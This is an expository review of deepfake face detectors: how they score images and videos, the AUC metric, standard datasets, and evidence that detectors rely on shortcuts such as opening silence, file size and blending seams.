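# Robust and trustworthy deepfake face detectors, and what benchmark accuracy leaves out

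## How face deepfake detectors work and how they are scored

A deepfake face is a face in an image or video that artificial intelligence has generated or altered. The word, a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", dates from late 2017, when Reddit users began sharing videos in which software had put celebrities' faces on other people's bodies. People now use the same techniques for film production and satire, and also for fraud, disinformation and non-consensual pornography. A deepfake face detector is a program that takes an image or video and returns a score for how likely it is to be fake. The best detectors separate real from fake almost perfectly on held-out material from the dataset they were trained on, but they often do much worse on material from elsewhere, so it is unclear what a high benchmark score shows.

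### Four kinds of deepfake face

Researchers commonly distinguish face swaps, lip-sync fakes, reenactments and full synthesis. The kinds differ in how much of the original recording survives.

In a face swap, software replaces one person's face with another's and keeps the original expression and head movement. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) describes the replaced area as running from chin to eyebrow and cheek to cheek. The hair, neck, body and background stay unchanged. A lip-sync fake changes only the mouth region, to match a new audio track.

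Reenactment keeps a person's identity but changes their expression to match the movements in a second video. Face2Face, a system from 2016, does this by fitting a 3D model to the face, rendering it with the new expression and blending the result into the original footage, which keeps the original surroundings. Newer reenactment methods generate the entire frame (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Celeb-DF++*), so they come close to full synthesis, in which no part of the frame is a recording. A common form of full synthesis is the avatar, a talking video that software makes from a single photograph. The two categories overlap enough that one standard dataset classes LivePortrait, a program that animates still portraits, as reenactment, while another classes it as an avatar generator.

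A compositional deepfake is made by pasting a synthesised face region into a real frame. Fully synthetic video is becoming more common, but recent academic face datasets are still mostly compositional, according to *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026). Most of the picture in such a fake is genuine, so a detector that examines the wrong part has little evidence of forgery to find. In *Human Action CLIPs* (2024), a model built to recognise AI-generated body movement was tested on 100 real videos and 100 face-swap and lip-sync fakes in which everything except the face was authentic. It reached only 55.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

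### From video to score

Most face deepfake detectors begin by cropping the image to the face. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) introduced GenD, which is a good example because it has few parts and high scores.

The program takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a video, and a separate model, RetinaFace, finds the largest face in each frame. The program then aligns the face to a standard position, draws a box around it, enlarges the box by a factor of 1.3 to include a little of the surroundings, and resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels. The detector receives only this crop. The program drops any video in which RetinaFace finds no face. It dropped 296 of the 5,000 videos that Yermakov and colleagues drew from one dataset, so the published score covers only the rest.

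Each crop then goes into an image encoder, a large neural network already trained on a vast collection of ordinary pictures, which turns the crop into a list of 1,024 numbers. GenD comes in three versions, each built on a different encoder: CLIP, from OpenAI, and Perception Encoder (PE) and DINOv3, both from Meta. The program scales the list to a standard vector length, and a linear classifier, essentially a weighted sum of the numbers, converts it into a probability that the frame is fake. The video's score is the average of the 32 probabilities, so the order of the frames doesn't affect it. Yermakov and colleagues tried adding a component that relates frames to one another, but it brought no noticeable improvement.

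An encoder trained on ordinary pictures is not yet a good detector. Freezing the encoder and training only the final classifier, a method called a linear probe, shows what the encoder's features already contain. With PE as the encoder, this gave an average AUC of 70.7% on unfamiliar datasets (AUC is defined below; 50% is chance). Retraining the entire network with CLIP as the encoder did worse, averaging below 60%, because the network quickly overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely to work well on others.

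GenD takes a middle course. Training changes the final classifier and the encoder's layer-normalisation parameters, which are scale and shift factors that the network applies to its own intermediate values. They make up about 0.03% of all parameters. With PE, this step accounts for nearly the whole gain, from 70.7% to 91.0%. The training objective starts from cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the right answer. GenD adds two terms to it:

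- an alignment term, the average squared distance between the feature lists of items in the same class, which pulls fakes towards fakes and real faces towards real faces;
- a uniformity term, which pushes the feature lists as a whole to spread out evenly instead of crowding into one region.

With both terms the average rises to 91.4%.

### Threshold, accuracy and AUC

A score becomes a verdict only once someone chooses a threshold above which an item counts as fake. The true positive rate is the share of fakes that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of real items that do. Accuracy is the share of all items classified correctly.

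Suppose a detector gives three real videos the scores 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and three fakes the scores 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.50, it flags two of the three fakes (a true positive rate of 67%) and one of the three real videos (a false positive rate of 33%). It classifies four of the six videos correctly, so its accuracy is 67%. The same detector reaches 83% accuracy if the threshold is raised to 0.65, because it no longer flags the real video and misses no additional fakes. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also gives 83%, because the detector then catches all three fakes but still flags one real video.

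AUC, short for "area under the curve" and also written AUROC, removes the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item:

AUC = (pairs in which the fake scores higher + half of all ties) ÷ (all fake–real pairs)

Three fakes and three real videos make nine fake-real pairs. The fakes at 0.90 and 0.70 both rank above all three real videos. The fake at 0.40 ranks above the real videos at 0.10 and 0.30 but below the one at 0.60. The fake therefore ranks higher in 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUC of 88.9%. The "curve" in the name plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls, and the area under it is also 8/9. A detector that ranks every fake above every real video has an AUC of 100%.

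Luo, Chen and Liu (2026) explain in *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection with Semantic Fine-grained Alignment* that the field prefers AUC to accuracy largely because its datasets are imbalanced. One common test set holds 178 real videos and 5,240 fakes. A program that called every video fake would be 96.7% accurate on it, but its AUC would be 50% because every real-fake pair would be a tie. AUC's main limits are that it measures ranking within one dataset and doesn't show where to set the threshold. Published figures for video detectors are usually computed per video after averaging over frames, as are the AUC figures below for GenD and its rivals.

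### The standard datasets

Most detectors are still trained on FaceForensics++ (FF++). For *FaceForensics++* (2019), Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues collected 1,000 YouTube videos, screening them by hand for nearly front-facing, unobstructed faces because the manipulation software of the time failed on others. They altered every video with four methods: two that swap faces (DeepFakes and FaceSwap) and two that change expressions (Face2Face and NeuralTextures). The standard split assigns 720 of the original videos to training, 140 to validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 140 to the final test. The survey *Deepfake Detection* (2022) reports that the dataset later gained another 1,000 fakes, made from the same real videos with the face-swap model FaceShifter.

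Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) built *Celeb-DF* because the fakes in early datasets had poor visual quality and did not resemble those circulating online. They used an improved face-swap process to make 5,639 fakes of celebrities. The dataset's real videos are 590 YouTube clips of interviews with 59 people. Its 2025 successor, Celeb-DF++, keeps those real videos and increases the number of fakes to 53,196, made with 22 methods that cover face swap, reenactment and "talking face", in which an audio track drives the lips.

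The Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset (DFDC) comes from a public competition run by Facebook and contains 23,654 real videos and 104,500 fakes of paid actors. DeepSpeak is more recent and shows people talking into their own webcams. According to *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025), its first version held 21.2 hours of real video of 219 people and 26.8 hours of face-swap and lip-sync fakes. Version 2.0, generated in April 2025 with different people, added avatars, which make up just over half of the fakes in its test set.

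In-dataset testing uses held-out items from the dataset used for training. The people may be new, but the manipulation programs, type of footage and compression are the same. Cross-dataset testing uses a different dataset, where any of these may change. Richings and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, ran both tests with a fairly simple detector on two versions of the DeepSpeak dataset. Trained and tested on version 1.1, it reached an AUC of 99.7%. The same detector scored 90.2% on version 2.0, and the share of fakes it caught fell from 98.7% to 64.2%. When the detector was trained on version 2.0 and tested on 1.1, its AUC fell less, from 99.8% to 94.5%.

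### One detector on fifteen test sets

GenD shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Yermakov and colleagues trained it on FF++ alone and tested it on FF++ and 14 other datasets. The PE version averages 98.9% on the four FF++ manipulations and 91.4% on the other 14. It scores 78.6% on DeepSpeak v2. The table gives its results on the datasets introduced above.

| Test set | Kinds of fake | Real / fake test videos | AUC of GenD (PE) |
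|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ (in-dataset) | face swap, reenactment | 140 / 560 | 98.9% |
| Celeb-DF v2 | face swap | 178 / 340 | 95.0% |
| Celeb-DF++ | face swap, reenactment, talking face | 178 / 5,239 | 89.5% |
| DeepSpeak v1.1 | face swap, lip-sync | 1,416 / 1,497 | 87.8% |
| DFDC | mostly face swap | 2,315 / 2,389 | 82.2% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | face swap, lip-sync, avatar | 1,863 / 1,416 | 78.6% |

A 20-point fall from FF++ to DeepSpeak v2 means that GenD puts more than 1 in 5 fake–real pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 1 in 90 on FF++. With the threshold set so that 5% of DeepSpeak v2's real videos count as fake, GenD catches 42.7% of the fakes.

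The age of a dataset does not explain the spread, since GenD scores 97.9% on IDForge, from 2024, and only 82.2% on the much older DFDC. The kind of fake matters more, at least within DeepSpeak v2. Yermakov and colleagues (2026) broke down the result by the program that made the fakes. GenD reached 94.6% on face swaps from FaceFusion, but between 64.4% and 79.1% on the three avatar generators. The average for the dataset therefore depends on how many fakes of each kind it contains.

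The label "cross-dataset" is slightly generous for two reasons. First, one of the 14 other datasets, FaceShifter, uses the same real videos as FF++. This hardly affects the average, which would be 91.7% without it. Second, and more important, Yermakov and colleagues used training and validation videos from four of the other datasets, including DeepSpeak v2, to decide which saved version of the model to use, because the FF++ validation videos were too similar to its training videos to help. GenD's parameters were not trained on DeepSpeak, and the test videos were kept separate, but the model that scored 78.6% was picked partly for doing well on similar videos. A detector chosen without that help might score lower.

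Scores have risen since. In *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Collins, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested GenD (PE) on videos they prepared themselves and got nearly the same figures, 98.6% on FF++ and 91.1% over 17 other datasets. Their best detector, also trained on FF++, reaches 99.4% and 92.8%, with 84.4% on DeepSpeak v2, which narrows the gap between FF++ and DeepSpeak v2 from about 20 points to about 15. They too selected their model partly on validation videos from DeepSpeak v2. On DFDC, where GenD (PE) had 82.2%, Luo and colleagues report 89.8%, and *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports 89.5%. In the 2026 paper, Yermakov and colleagues averaged the outputs of three detectors, including GenD, and reached 94.0% over 15 datasets but only 82.9% on DeepSpeak v2. These averages cover different lists of datasets,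 so small differences mean little.

One possible explanation for the gap is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that separates real from fake in its training dataset but is not a dependable sign of forgery outside it. A model can do this and still have a high AUC on FF++, so the report distinguishes several properties that people often confuse. Accuracy, in the broad sense that includes AUC, is performance on a particular test set. Generalisation is performance on fakes from methods or sources absent from training. Robustness is whether the verdict on a single item stays the same after someone compresses, resizes, filters or deliberately alters the file. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can learn what a verdict is based on, and a detector may be right for reasons that nobody can recover. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify a user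 in relying on the score for a particular decision, such as a newspaper editor deciding whether to publish a clip, so it depends on the user and the decision as well as on the detector.

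## What shortcut learning is and how it is shown in a detector

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on held-out data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ from it. For example, they trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned to use location instead of shape, which people use.

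The same thing has happened with medical images. One model they describe detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Recognising the hospital gave fairly good predictions because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

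Ordinary training does little to discourage shortcuts because it rewards any feature that separates the two classes. Cross-entropy, the penalty that GenD's training objective starts from, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A larger dataset seldom solves the problem because it usually contains systematic biases too. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that people decide which rule a model should have learned. With deepfake detectors, people usually expect the model to respond to traces of manipulation.

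### Overfitting, leakage and novelty

Detectors can also fail through overfitting, which in the strict sense lowers accuracy even on held-out items from the same dataset. A detector that scores 99% on held-out FF++ videos has not overfitted in this sense, but it may still use a shortcut, because the held-out videos contain the same regularities as the training videos.

Leakage occurs when test items, or something very close to them, are already in the training data. Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, found an example in FakeAVCeleb, a dataset of about 21,000 videos in which the face, the voice or both may be fake. Researchers often train on all but one kind of fake and test on the kind they left out. The usual protocol counts fakes from Wav2Lip, a lip-sync program, as two kinds, depending on whether the voice is real or synthetic, so a detector tested on one kind has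 already trained on the same visual manipulation. Splitting the data differently removes leakage but not a shortcut, which is present throughout the dataset.

Novelty is harder to separate from shortcut learning. A detector may have learned a genuine trace of one face-swap program that a newer program doesn't leave. This could also count as a shortcut by the definition above, since the rule works on one dataset and fails on another. But the trace is real evidence of forgery wherever it occurs, so a detector that depends on it will mainly miss new fakes. A detector that depends on features such as the lighting or the length of a pause will also raise false alarms, because those features occur in genuine videos too. Either novelty or a shortcut could explain a fall in AUC between two datasets.

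### The argument against benchmark scores

The case against taking benchmark scores at face value runs as follows:

1. Deepfake datasets contain features that have nothing to do with forgery but separate the real items from the fakes.
2. Detectors trained on these datasets base their scores on those features.
3. In the material that people need to check, the features are missing or point the other way.
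4. A high score on such a dataset therefore doesn't show skill at spotting forgery.

*Beyond Shortcut Learning* (2026) still describes over-reliance on "volatile, dataset-specific shortcuts" as a critical bottleneck for detectors meant to generalise.

The argument is stronger the more heavily detectors rely on such features. A detector that uses both a shortcut and real traces of manipulation has some forensic skill, but less than its benchmark score suggests. The claim about deployment explains why performance drops on real-world fakes, but a score earned through a shortcut would be poor evidence of forensic skill even if the shortcut also worked elsewhere.

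Geirhos and colleagues propose that researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. This rule, adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's maxim about animal behaviour, is a default assumption for when evidence is lacking. To show that a particular detector takes a shortcut, researchers have to find a feature that separates the classes and then establish that the detector uses it.

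### Identity leakage

*Implicit Identity Leakage* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to do this for face detectors. It starts from the observation that a swapped face keeps some features of the face it covers, so it matches neither person exactly. The fake class in a training set therefore contains slightly different identities from the real class. A detector could learn which facial appearances belong to which class without learning anything about manipulation, and that knowledge would be useless or misleading on a dataset of other people.

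They first checked whether detectors encode identity. They trained five standard image networks on FF++ to separate real from fake, then trained a linear probe on each network's features to name the person in the picture. The probes worked to varying degrees on FF++, Celeb-DF and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face-recognition dataset, even though the detectors were trained only on FF++ and without names. The probes worked especially well with stronger networks such as EfficientNet-b3.

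This shows that the features contain information about identity, but the detector may not use that information to classify a face as real or fake. The information may also predate the training on deepfakes, because Dong and colleagues build their detectors on networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, and such networks may already distinguish faces.

Their second experiment tried to measure how identity affects the verdict. They reasoned that identity lies in how the eyes, nose, mouth and other regions combine, so they looked for the part of the detector's output that no region produces by itself. They divided each face crop into a 16 × 16 grid and calculated an interaction score:

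I = [f(whole face) − f(blank)] − sum over all cells of [f(that cell alone) − f(blank)]

Here f is the detector's output, and "blank" is an input with every cell set to a neutral baseline value. The formula is a special case of a measure based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

Suppose there are only three cells. The detector gives 0.10 for the blank input and 0.90 for the whole face, a difference of 0.80. When the cells are shown one at a time, it gives 0.20, 0.30 and 0.15, which exceed the blank score by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, or 0.35 in total. The interaction score is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, the part of the output that appears only when the cells are shown together.

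Dong and colleagues then ranked individual frames by the interaction score alone. Across the five networks, the AUC ranged from 81.5% (ResNet-18) to 99.6% (ResNet-50) on FF++, and from 44.4% to 49.5% on Celeb-DF. They concluded that identity helps a detector on the dataset it was trained on but misleads it on other datasets.

The scores support a weaker conclusion, that the networks did about as well as guessing on Celeb-DF. Its test set has only 178 real videos, so a shortfall of about three points below 50% could easily be chance. All five networks fell below 50%, but they were tested on the same videos, so their results are not independent.

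The interaction score also measures more than identity. Its formula covers every cell in the crop, so it captures everything the detector derives from more than one cell, including a colour mismatch between cheek and forehead or a blending seam that crosses several cells. The single-cell terms are doubtful as well, because a picture that is blank except for one small square is unlike anything the detector was trained on.

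In some cases, the interaction score may only reflect the detector's overall output. An Xception detector that Dong and colleagues list for comparison scored 49.0% on Celeb-DF with its complete output, close to the 47.2% they give for Xception's interaction score. ResNet-34 fits their account better, with 64.1% on Celeb-DF for its complete output and only 47.2% for its interaction score, although the first figure is per video and the second per frame.

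Another difficulty is that Face2Face and NeuralTextures, the two expression-changing methods in FF++, are meant to preserve identity. Xception detectors trained on just one of these methods still reached 99.5% on held-out fakes made with the same method, and a mixture of two people's identities can hardly explain that result.

Dong and colleagues also built a detector designed to pay less attention to identity. They added three things to an ordinary ResNet-34:

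- random cropping, blur, noise and JPEG compression of the training images;
- extra fakes, many of them made by pasting only part of a fake face onto its real source image, so that the two images show nearly the same identity;
- a module that learns to locate the altered region, which directs the detector to local detail.

| Training | FF++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-34 | 99.9% | 64.1% | 48.7% |
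| With altered images | 99.7% | 80.1% | 62.5% |
| With extra fakes as well | 99.8% | 86.7% | 67.9% |
| With all three | 99.7% | 91.2% | 71.5% |

A linear probe recovered less identity information from the final detector than from an ordinary one. That fits the identity account, but each addition also has another effect. Blurring and compressing the training images makes a detector more tolerant of poor quality, and the extra fakes supply many new examples of manipulation traces. The table is better evidence for the more general point that the plain detector had learned something that transferred badly, and that its AUC on FF++ did not reveal this. The best and worst detectors differ by 27 points on Celeb-DF but by only 0.2 on FF++, where the worst is slightly ahead.

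### Leading silence

The clearest case of a detector using a shortcut involves sound. This case is relevant to face detectors because some of them analyse a video's soundtrack together with its picture.

The problem was first identified in audio-only research. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) examined ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset of real and synthetic speech. The real recordings tended to begin and end with much longer silences, probably because speech synthesisers usually produce none. A small neural network given only the length of the opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real items, and guessing gives 50%.

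Full-scale detectors used the silence too. The equal error rate of one detector trained on the original recordings rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence from the test recordings.

Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, found a similar flaw in two widely used video datasets, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M. In these datasets the direction is reversed, and the fakes open with a very brief silence. On FakeAVCeleb this feature alone gives an AUC of 98.4%, and trimming the silence lowers it to 54.8%. Klemt and colleagues traced the silence to the fakes with synthetic voices, all of which came from one speech program. Face swaps and lip-sync fakes that keep the real soundtrack largely lack it.

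To find out whether a detector would exploit the silence, Klemt and colleagues built one that analyses picture and sound together, and tested it on kinds of fake left out of its training. On videos with a real face and a synthetic voice, one version reached an AUC of nearly 100%. When they trimmed the opening silence, its AUC fell to 53.7%. On lip-sync fakes, where the picture also contains evidence, trimming lowered its AUC less, from 99.3% to 89.7%.

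The detector had always seen the beginning of each training video, so the researchers trained it on clips with random starting points instead. It then scored 93.9% on the videos with synthetic voices and lost only about one point after trimming. So it could learn other ways to recognise these fakes, but did not while the silence was available.

The near-perfect score before trimming was also misleading as evidence that the detector could generalise to a new kind of fake. The detector had never trained on videos that combined a real face with a synthetic voice, but these videos opened with the same silence as fakes in its training set.

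DeepSpeak v1 has a milder version of the problem. Most of its videos begin with some silence, and the lengths are broadly balanced between real and fake videos, except that fakes from two lip-sync programs dominate the very shortest silences. Detectors trained without random starting points lost between 4 and 9 points of AUC on those fakes after trimming, so even a modest imbalance can affect a detector.

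Silence can contain legitimate evidence of forgery. Müller and colleagues note that the silence in a real recording contains faint background and microphone noise, which a synthesiser may fail to reproduce. But the length of the silence depends mostly on how the files were prepared, so longer silence can indicate a real recording in one dataset and a fake in another. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) reports that a classifier that uses only silence has an equal error rate of 18.8% on ASVspoof 2019. On In-the-Wild, an audio dataset in which the fakes have the longer opening silence, the same approach has an equal error rate of between 49% and 58%, no better than guessing.

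### File size

Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, looked for a cue that does not require the picture or sound. They ranked videos by file size, treating larger files as more likely to be fake, and then by file size per second, because longer videos take up more space. The table compares these results with the result for silence.

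| Dataset | Feature used alone | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | opening silence | 98.4% |
| FakeAVCeleb | file size | 66.3% |
| FakeAVCeleb | file size per second | 85.8% |
| 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge | file size | 70.1% |
| 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge | file size per second | 91.2% |
| DFDC | file size | 50.0% |

The result for DFDC suggests that deepfake files are not inherently large. The pattern in the other two datasets probably arose because their makers created each fake from an existing video and then saved it again, perhaps with different compression settings, but Astrid and Foteinopoulou did not establish the cause. The figures for FakeAVCeleb come from a small test set of 70 real and 70 fake videos.

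Cross-dataset testing would not have exposed this cue. A simple classifier trained on size and duration from the 1M-Deepfakes dataset scored 84.9% on FakeAVCeleb, and one trained on FakeAVCeleb scored 86.5% on 1M-Deepfakes. Two datasets can share a flaw in their preparation, so a high score on an unfamiliar dataset doesn't rule out a shortcut.

It is unknown whether any face detector benefits from differences in file size. A detector such as GenD has no access to file size, but differences in compression can leave traces in the frames that a detector could pick up. Astrid and Foteinopoulou did not test this. They suggest re-encoding all the videos the same way, or comparing detectors on real and fake videos of matching file size.

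### Paired and unpaired training

Silence and file size are cues that researchers thought to measure, but Yermakov and colleagues, who built GenD, tried to remove many possible shortcuts at once without identifying them. They paired each fake in the training set with the real video it came from. The detector can't use the background, camera or lighting to tell the two apart, because both videos share them. If the fakes and the real videos came from different sources, any difference in setting between the two groups could become a shortcut.

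One experiment used 20 paired and 20 unpaired training sets drawn from FF++. All 40 contained the same real videos and equal numbers of fakes. In the paired sets, every fake was made from one of the real videos in the set, and in the unpaired sets none were. The same kind of detector was trained on each set, and its AUC was tracked on the training data and on validation videos from other datasets.

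Detectors trained on unpaired sets fitted their training data faster but reached a lower AUC on the validation videos. The same pattern appeared with other encoders and training datasets. One would expect this if the unpaired sets offered an easier way to separate the classes that didn't carry over to new material. A lack of variety cannot explain the lower AUC, because the unpaired sets contain a greater variety of source videos, which would normally help a detector.

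The experiment gives good evidence that a face detector can use the content of a video as a shortcut, but it doesn't identify which part of the content is responsible. It might be the background, the lighting, the person or a combination. The experiment also explains little of GenD's 20-point fall between FF++ and DeepSpeak v2, because GenD was already trained on paired data.

Pairing cannot remove cues that come from making or saving the fake. In both datasets where file size predicts the label, the fakes were generated from existing videos, but file sizes still differ between real and fake. Pairing also cannot remove an opening pause in a synthetic voice, or the seam where a synthesised face meets a real frame, although the seam is at least a product of the manipulation.

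### What each kind of test can prove

A probe can show that a detector's features contain certain information. To show that the information affects the detector's output, researchers have to change it and see whether the score changes. Testing identity this way would mean changing who a person appears to be while keeping every trace of manipulation the same. This is difficult because face-editing tools leave traces of their own.

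A single-feature classifier can prove that a score is attainable without any ability to detect forgery, but it doesn't show how a particular detector reached the same score. For example, two detectors score above 99.8% on FakeAVCeleb using only the picture, so they cannot have used the silence. A poor result from one feature doesn't prove that a dataset is clean either, since a feature may be informative only in combination with another, as file size is with duration.

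Removing a cue from the test items comes closest to proving that a detector uses it, because everything else about the items can stay the same. But the altered items may be unfamiliar to the detector, which could by itself lower its score, and the removal may also take out genuine evidence, such as the microphone noise in a silence. Müller and colleagues addressed the unfamiliarity by also trimming silence from the training recordings for a detector called RawNet2. Its equal error rate still rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. This increase shows how much harder the task is without the silence, but not how much the original detector depended on it.

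Researchers can also break the link between the cue and the label by giving the cue to both classes in training or by moving it to the opposite class in a test. If adding a short silence to genuine videos made a detector classify them as fake, it would almost certainly have learned to treat the silence as a sign of fakery. But like other methods aimed at a single cue, this works only for features that someone has already thought of. Paired training covers many unnamed features at once but doesn't show which of them mattered.

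## Blending seams as a shortcut or as legitimate evidence

The seam around a pasted face, which paired training leaves in place, is hard to classify as a shortcut or as legitimate evidence, because forgery causes it but ordinary retouching can too. In 2026 Yermakov and colleagues proposed, as the Alpha Blending Hypothesis, that the best recent single-frame detectors work mainly by picking up such seams, and much less by recognising implausible details or traces of the AI generator.

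### How a pasted face leaves a seam

Alpha blending is a common last step in making a compositional deepfake. It combines two images pixel by pixel:

I = M ⊙ I_F + (1 − M) ⊙ I_B

I_F is the image with the new face, I_B is the original frame, and ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. The mask M gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 takes the pixel from the new face, 0 keeps the original, and 0.5 averages the two.

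Suppose the edge of the new face crosses five pixels of evenly lit skin, with a brightness of 100 in the original frame and 120 in the new face.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mask | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Result | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| Hard mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

With the soft mask, the third pixel is 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 100 = 110. The hard mask produces a jump of 20.

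Face-swap software usually corrects the colour of the new face first, which reduces the colour difference at the seam, but the fine texture still differs. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) explains that sensors, lenses and compression leave faint patterns that run fairly evenly through a picture, and a pasted region interrupts them. Averaging the two images at the seam also weakens the grain. If their grain is independent and equally strong, a half-and-half mix has about 71% as much (1/√2), so the transition is smoother than the skin on either side.

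The Face X-ray method trains a network to output a map of the seam, with a value of 4M(1 − M) at each pixel. For the soft mask above, the values are 0, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0. Trained only on blends of two real faces, the network reached an AUC of 98.5% on FF++. Blends also helped an ordinary classifier. An Xception network trained on fakes from one FF++ method, DeepFakes, scored 49.1% on fakes from another, FaceSwap. The same architecture scored 89.3% on the FaceSwap fakes when it was trained on blends of real faces instead.

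### Self-blended images

Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, went a step further and blended each face with itself. Their recipe for a self-blended image (SBI) is:

1. Copy a real image, and alter either the copy or the original by shifting its colour, brightness or contrast and by downsampling or sharpening it.
2. Slightly resize and move the version that will supply the face, so that the features no longer line up exactly.
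3. Draw a mask around the face from 81 automatically located landmarks, then distort its outline and blur its edge.
4. Multiply the mask by a factor between 0.25 and 1, which makes some blends fainter than others, and combine the two versions with the formula above.

A self-blended image shows the same person with the same expression and contains no AI-generated content. A network trained only on FF++'s real videos and self-blends made from them still scored 99.6% on the FF++ deepfakes and 93.2% on Celeb-DF v2.

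### Three tests of the hypothesis

For the first test, Yermakov and colleagues replaced all the deepfakes in nine datasets with self-blends of the real videos. They then ran detectors that had been trained on FF++ and never on self-blends. The average AUC ranged from 90.6% for FS-VFM, whose encoder was trained on face images, to 97.6% for GenD. GenD has a lower average, 92.8%, on the actual deepfakes in those datasets.

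Blending is therefore enough to raise a detector's score. The test doesn't show how much the detector depends on blending when a deepfake also contains other evidence. The seam is also not the only unusual thing about a self-blend, since part of the picture has been recoloured or resampled. A self-blend can score higher than most real videos and still fall below the threshold for a "fake" verdict.

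An older result, however, suggests that training on FF++ doesn't teach every network a general sensitivity to blending. When Shiohara and Yamasaki plotted the features of a network trained on FF++ deepfakes, the self-blends appeared among the real faces, though a two-dimensional plot can hide differences.

The second test changed the training data. Yermakov and colleagues trained a detector with the PE encoder on 720 real and 2,880 fake items from FF++. They then repeated the training with 720 self-blends added, labelled "real" in one run and "fake" in another.

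| Training data | AUC on FF++ | AUC on DeepSpeak v2 | Mean over 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ alone | 96.6% | 72.1% | 89.3% |
| With self-blends labelled "real" | 94.7% | 58.8% | 82.8% |
| With self-blends labelled "fake" | 97.2% | 74.2% | 91.1% |

Labelling self-blends "real" trains the detector to ignore blending, and doing so lowered the mean by 6.5 points. Validation scores also fell when the encoder was CLIP or DINOv3. A detector that relied on generator traces, which self-blends lack, should have lost little. The detector still reached 82.8%, so either it had other evidence to use or it had only partly learned to ignore seams.

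The third test used 178 real videos from Celeb-DF v2. Yermakov and colleagues cut out each face, brightened it and pasted it back. They also brightened whole frames in the real class so that brightness alone would not distinguish the two classes. When the mask had a hard edge, a 10% change was enough for GenD to separate the edited videos from the others with an AUC above 96%, but a blurred edge required a change of about 60%.

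Other detectors reacted less strongly. Effort and ForAda, both built on CLIP, scored about 80% and 78% on a hard-edged 10% change, though both reached about 98% at 20%. FS-VFM levelled off near 75% even when the face was twice as bright. The blurred version is also an alpha blend, so this test mainly shows sensitivity to sharp edges, and a hard-edged bright patch is cruder than most face swaps.

### Other ways of blending

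Yermakov and colleagues repeated the first two tests with two other techniques, Poisson and Laplacian blending. Poisson blending copies the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of their values, so the inserted face takes on the surrounding colour. Laplacian blending mixes coarse shading over a wide band and fine detail over a narrow one.

GenD separated real faces from Poisson self-blends with a mean AUC of 97.7% and from Laplacian self-blends with 95.1%, so it is sensitive to more than alpha blending. FS-VFM scored 92.1% and 84.0%, respectively. But adding these self-blends to the training data made little difference. The mean AUC fell from 89.3% to 88.2% (Poisson) and 87.3% (Laplacian) when they were labelled "real", and was 89.7% and 89.3% when they were labelled "fake".

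The small drops make the 6.5-point drop more convincing. If the detector had done worse only because altered faces were labeled "real", all three kinds of self-blend should have lowered its score by similar amounts. The simplest explanation is that alpha blending is the kind that matters in the FF++ fakes and in most of the test sets. With only one score for each setting, though, differences of a point or two may be noise.

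### A detector trained without deepfakes

If seams provide most of the signal, a detector should be able to learn without deepfakes. To test this, Yermakov and colleagues built BlenD, which has nearly the same design as GenD. They trained it on 25,000 real images from ScaleDF, a large and varied collection, and one self-blend of each. BlenD averaged 91.3% over 15 datasets, compared with 90.4% for GenD. Most of the benefit of adding real images came from the first 5,000.

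BlenD did benefit indirectly from deepfakes. Its developers, like GenD's, chose the final version using validation videos from some of the test datasets, including 4,474 fakes.

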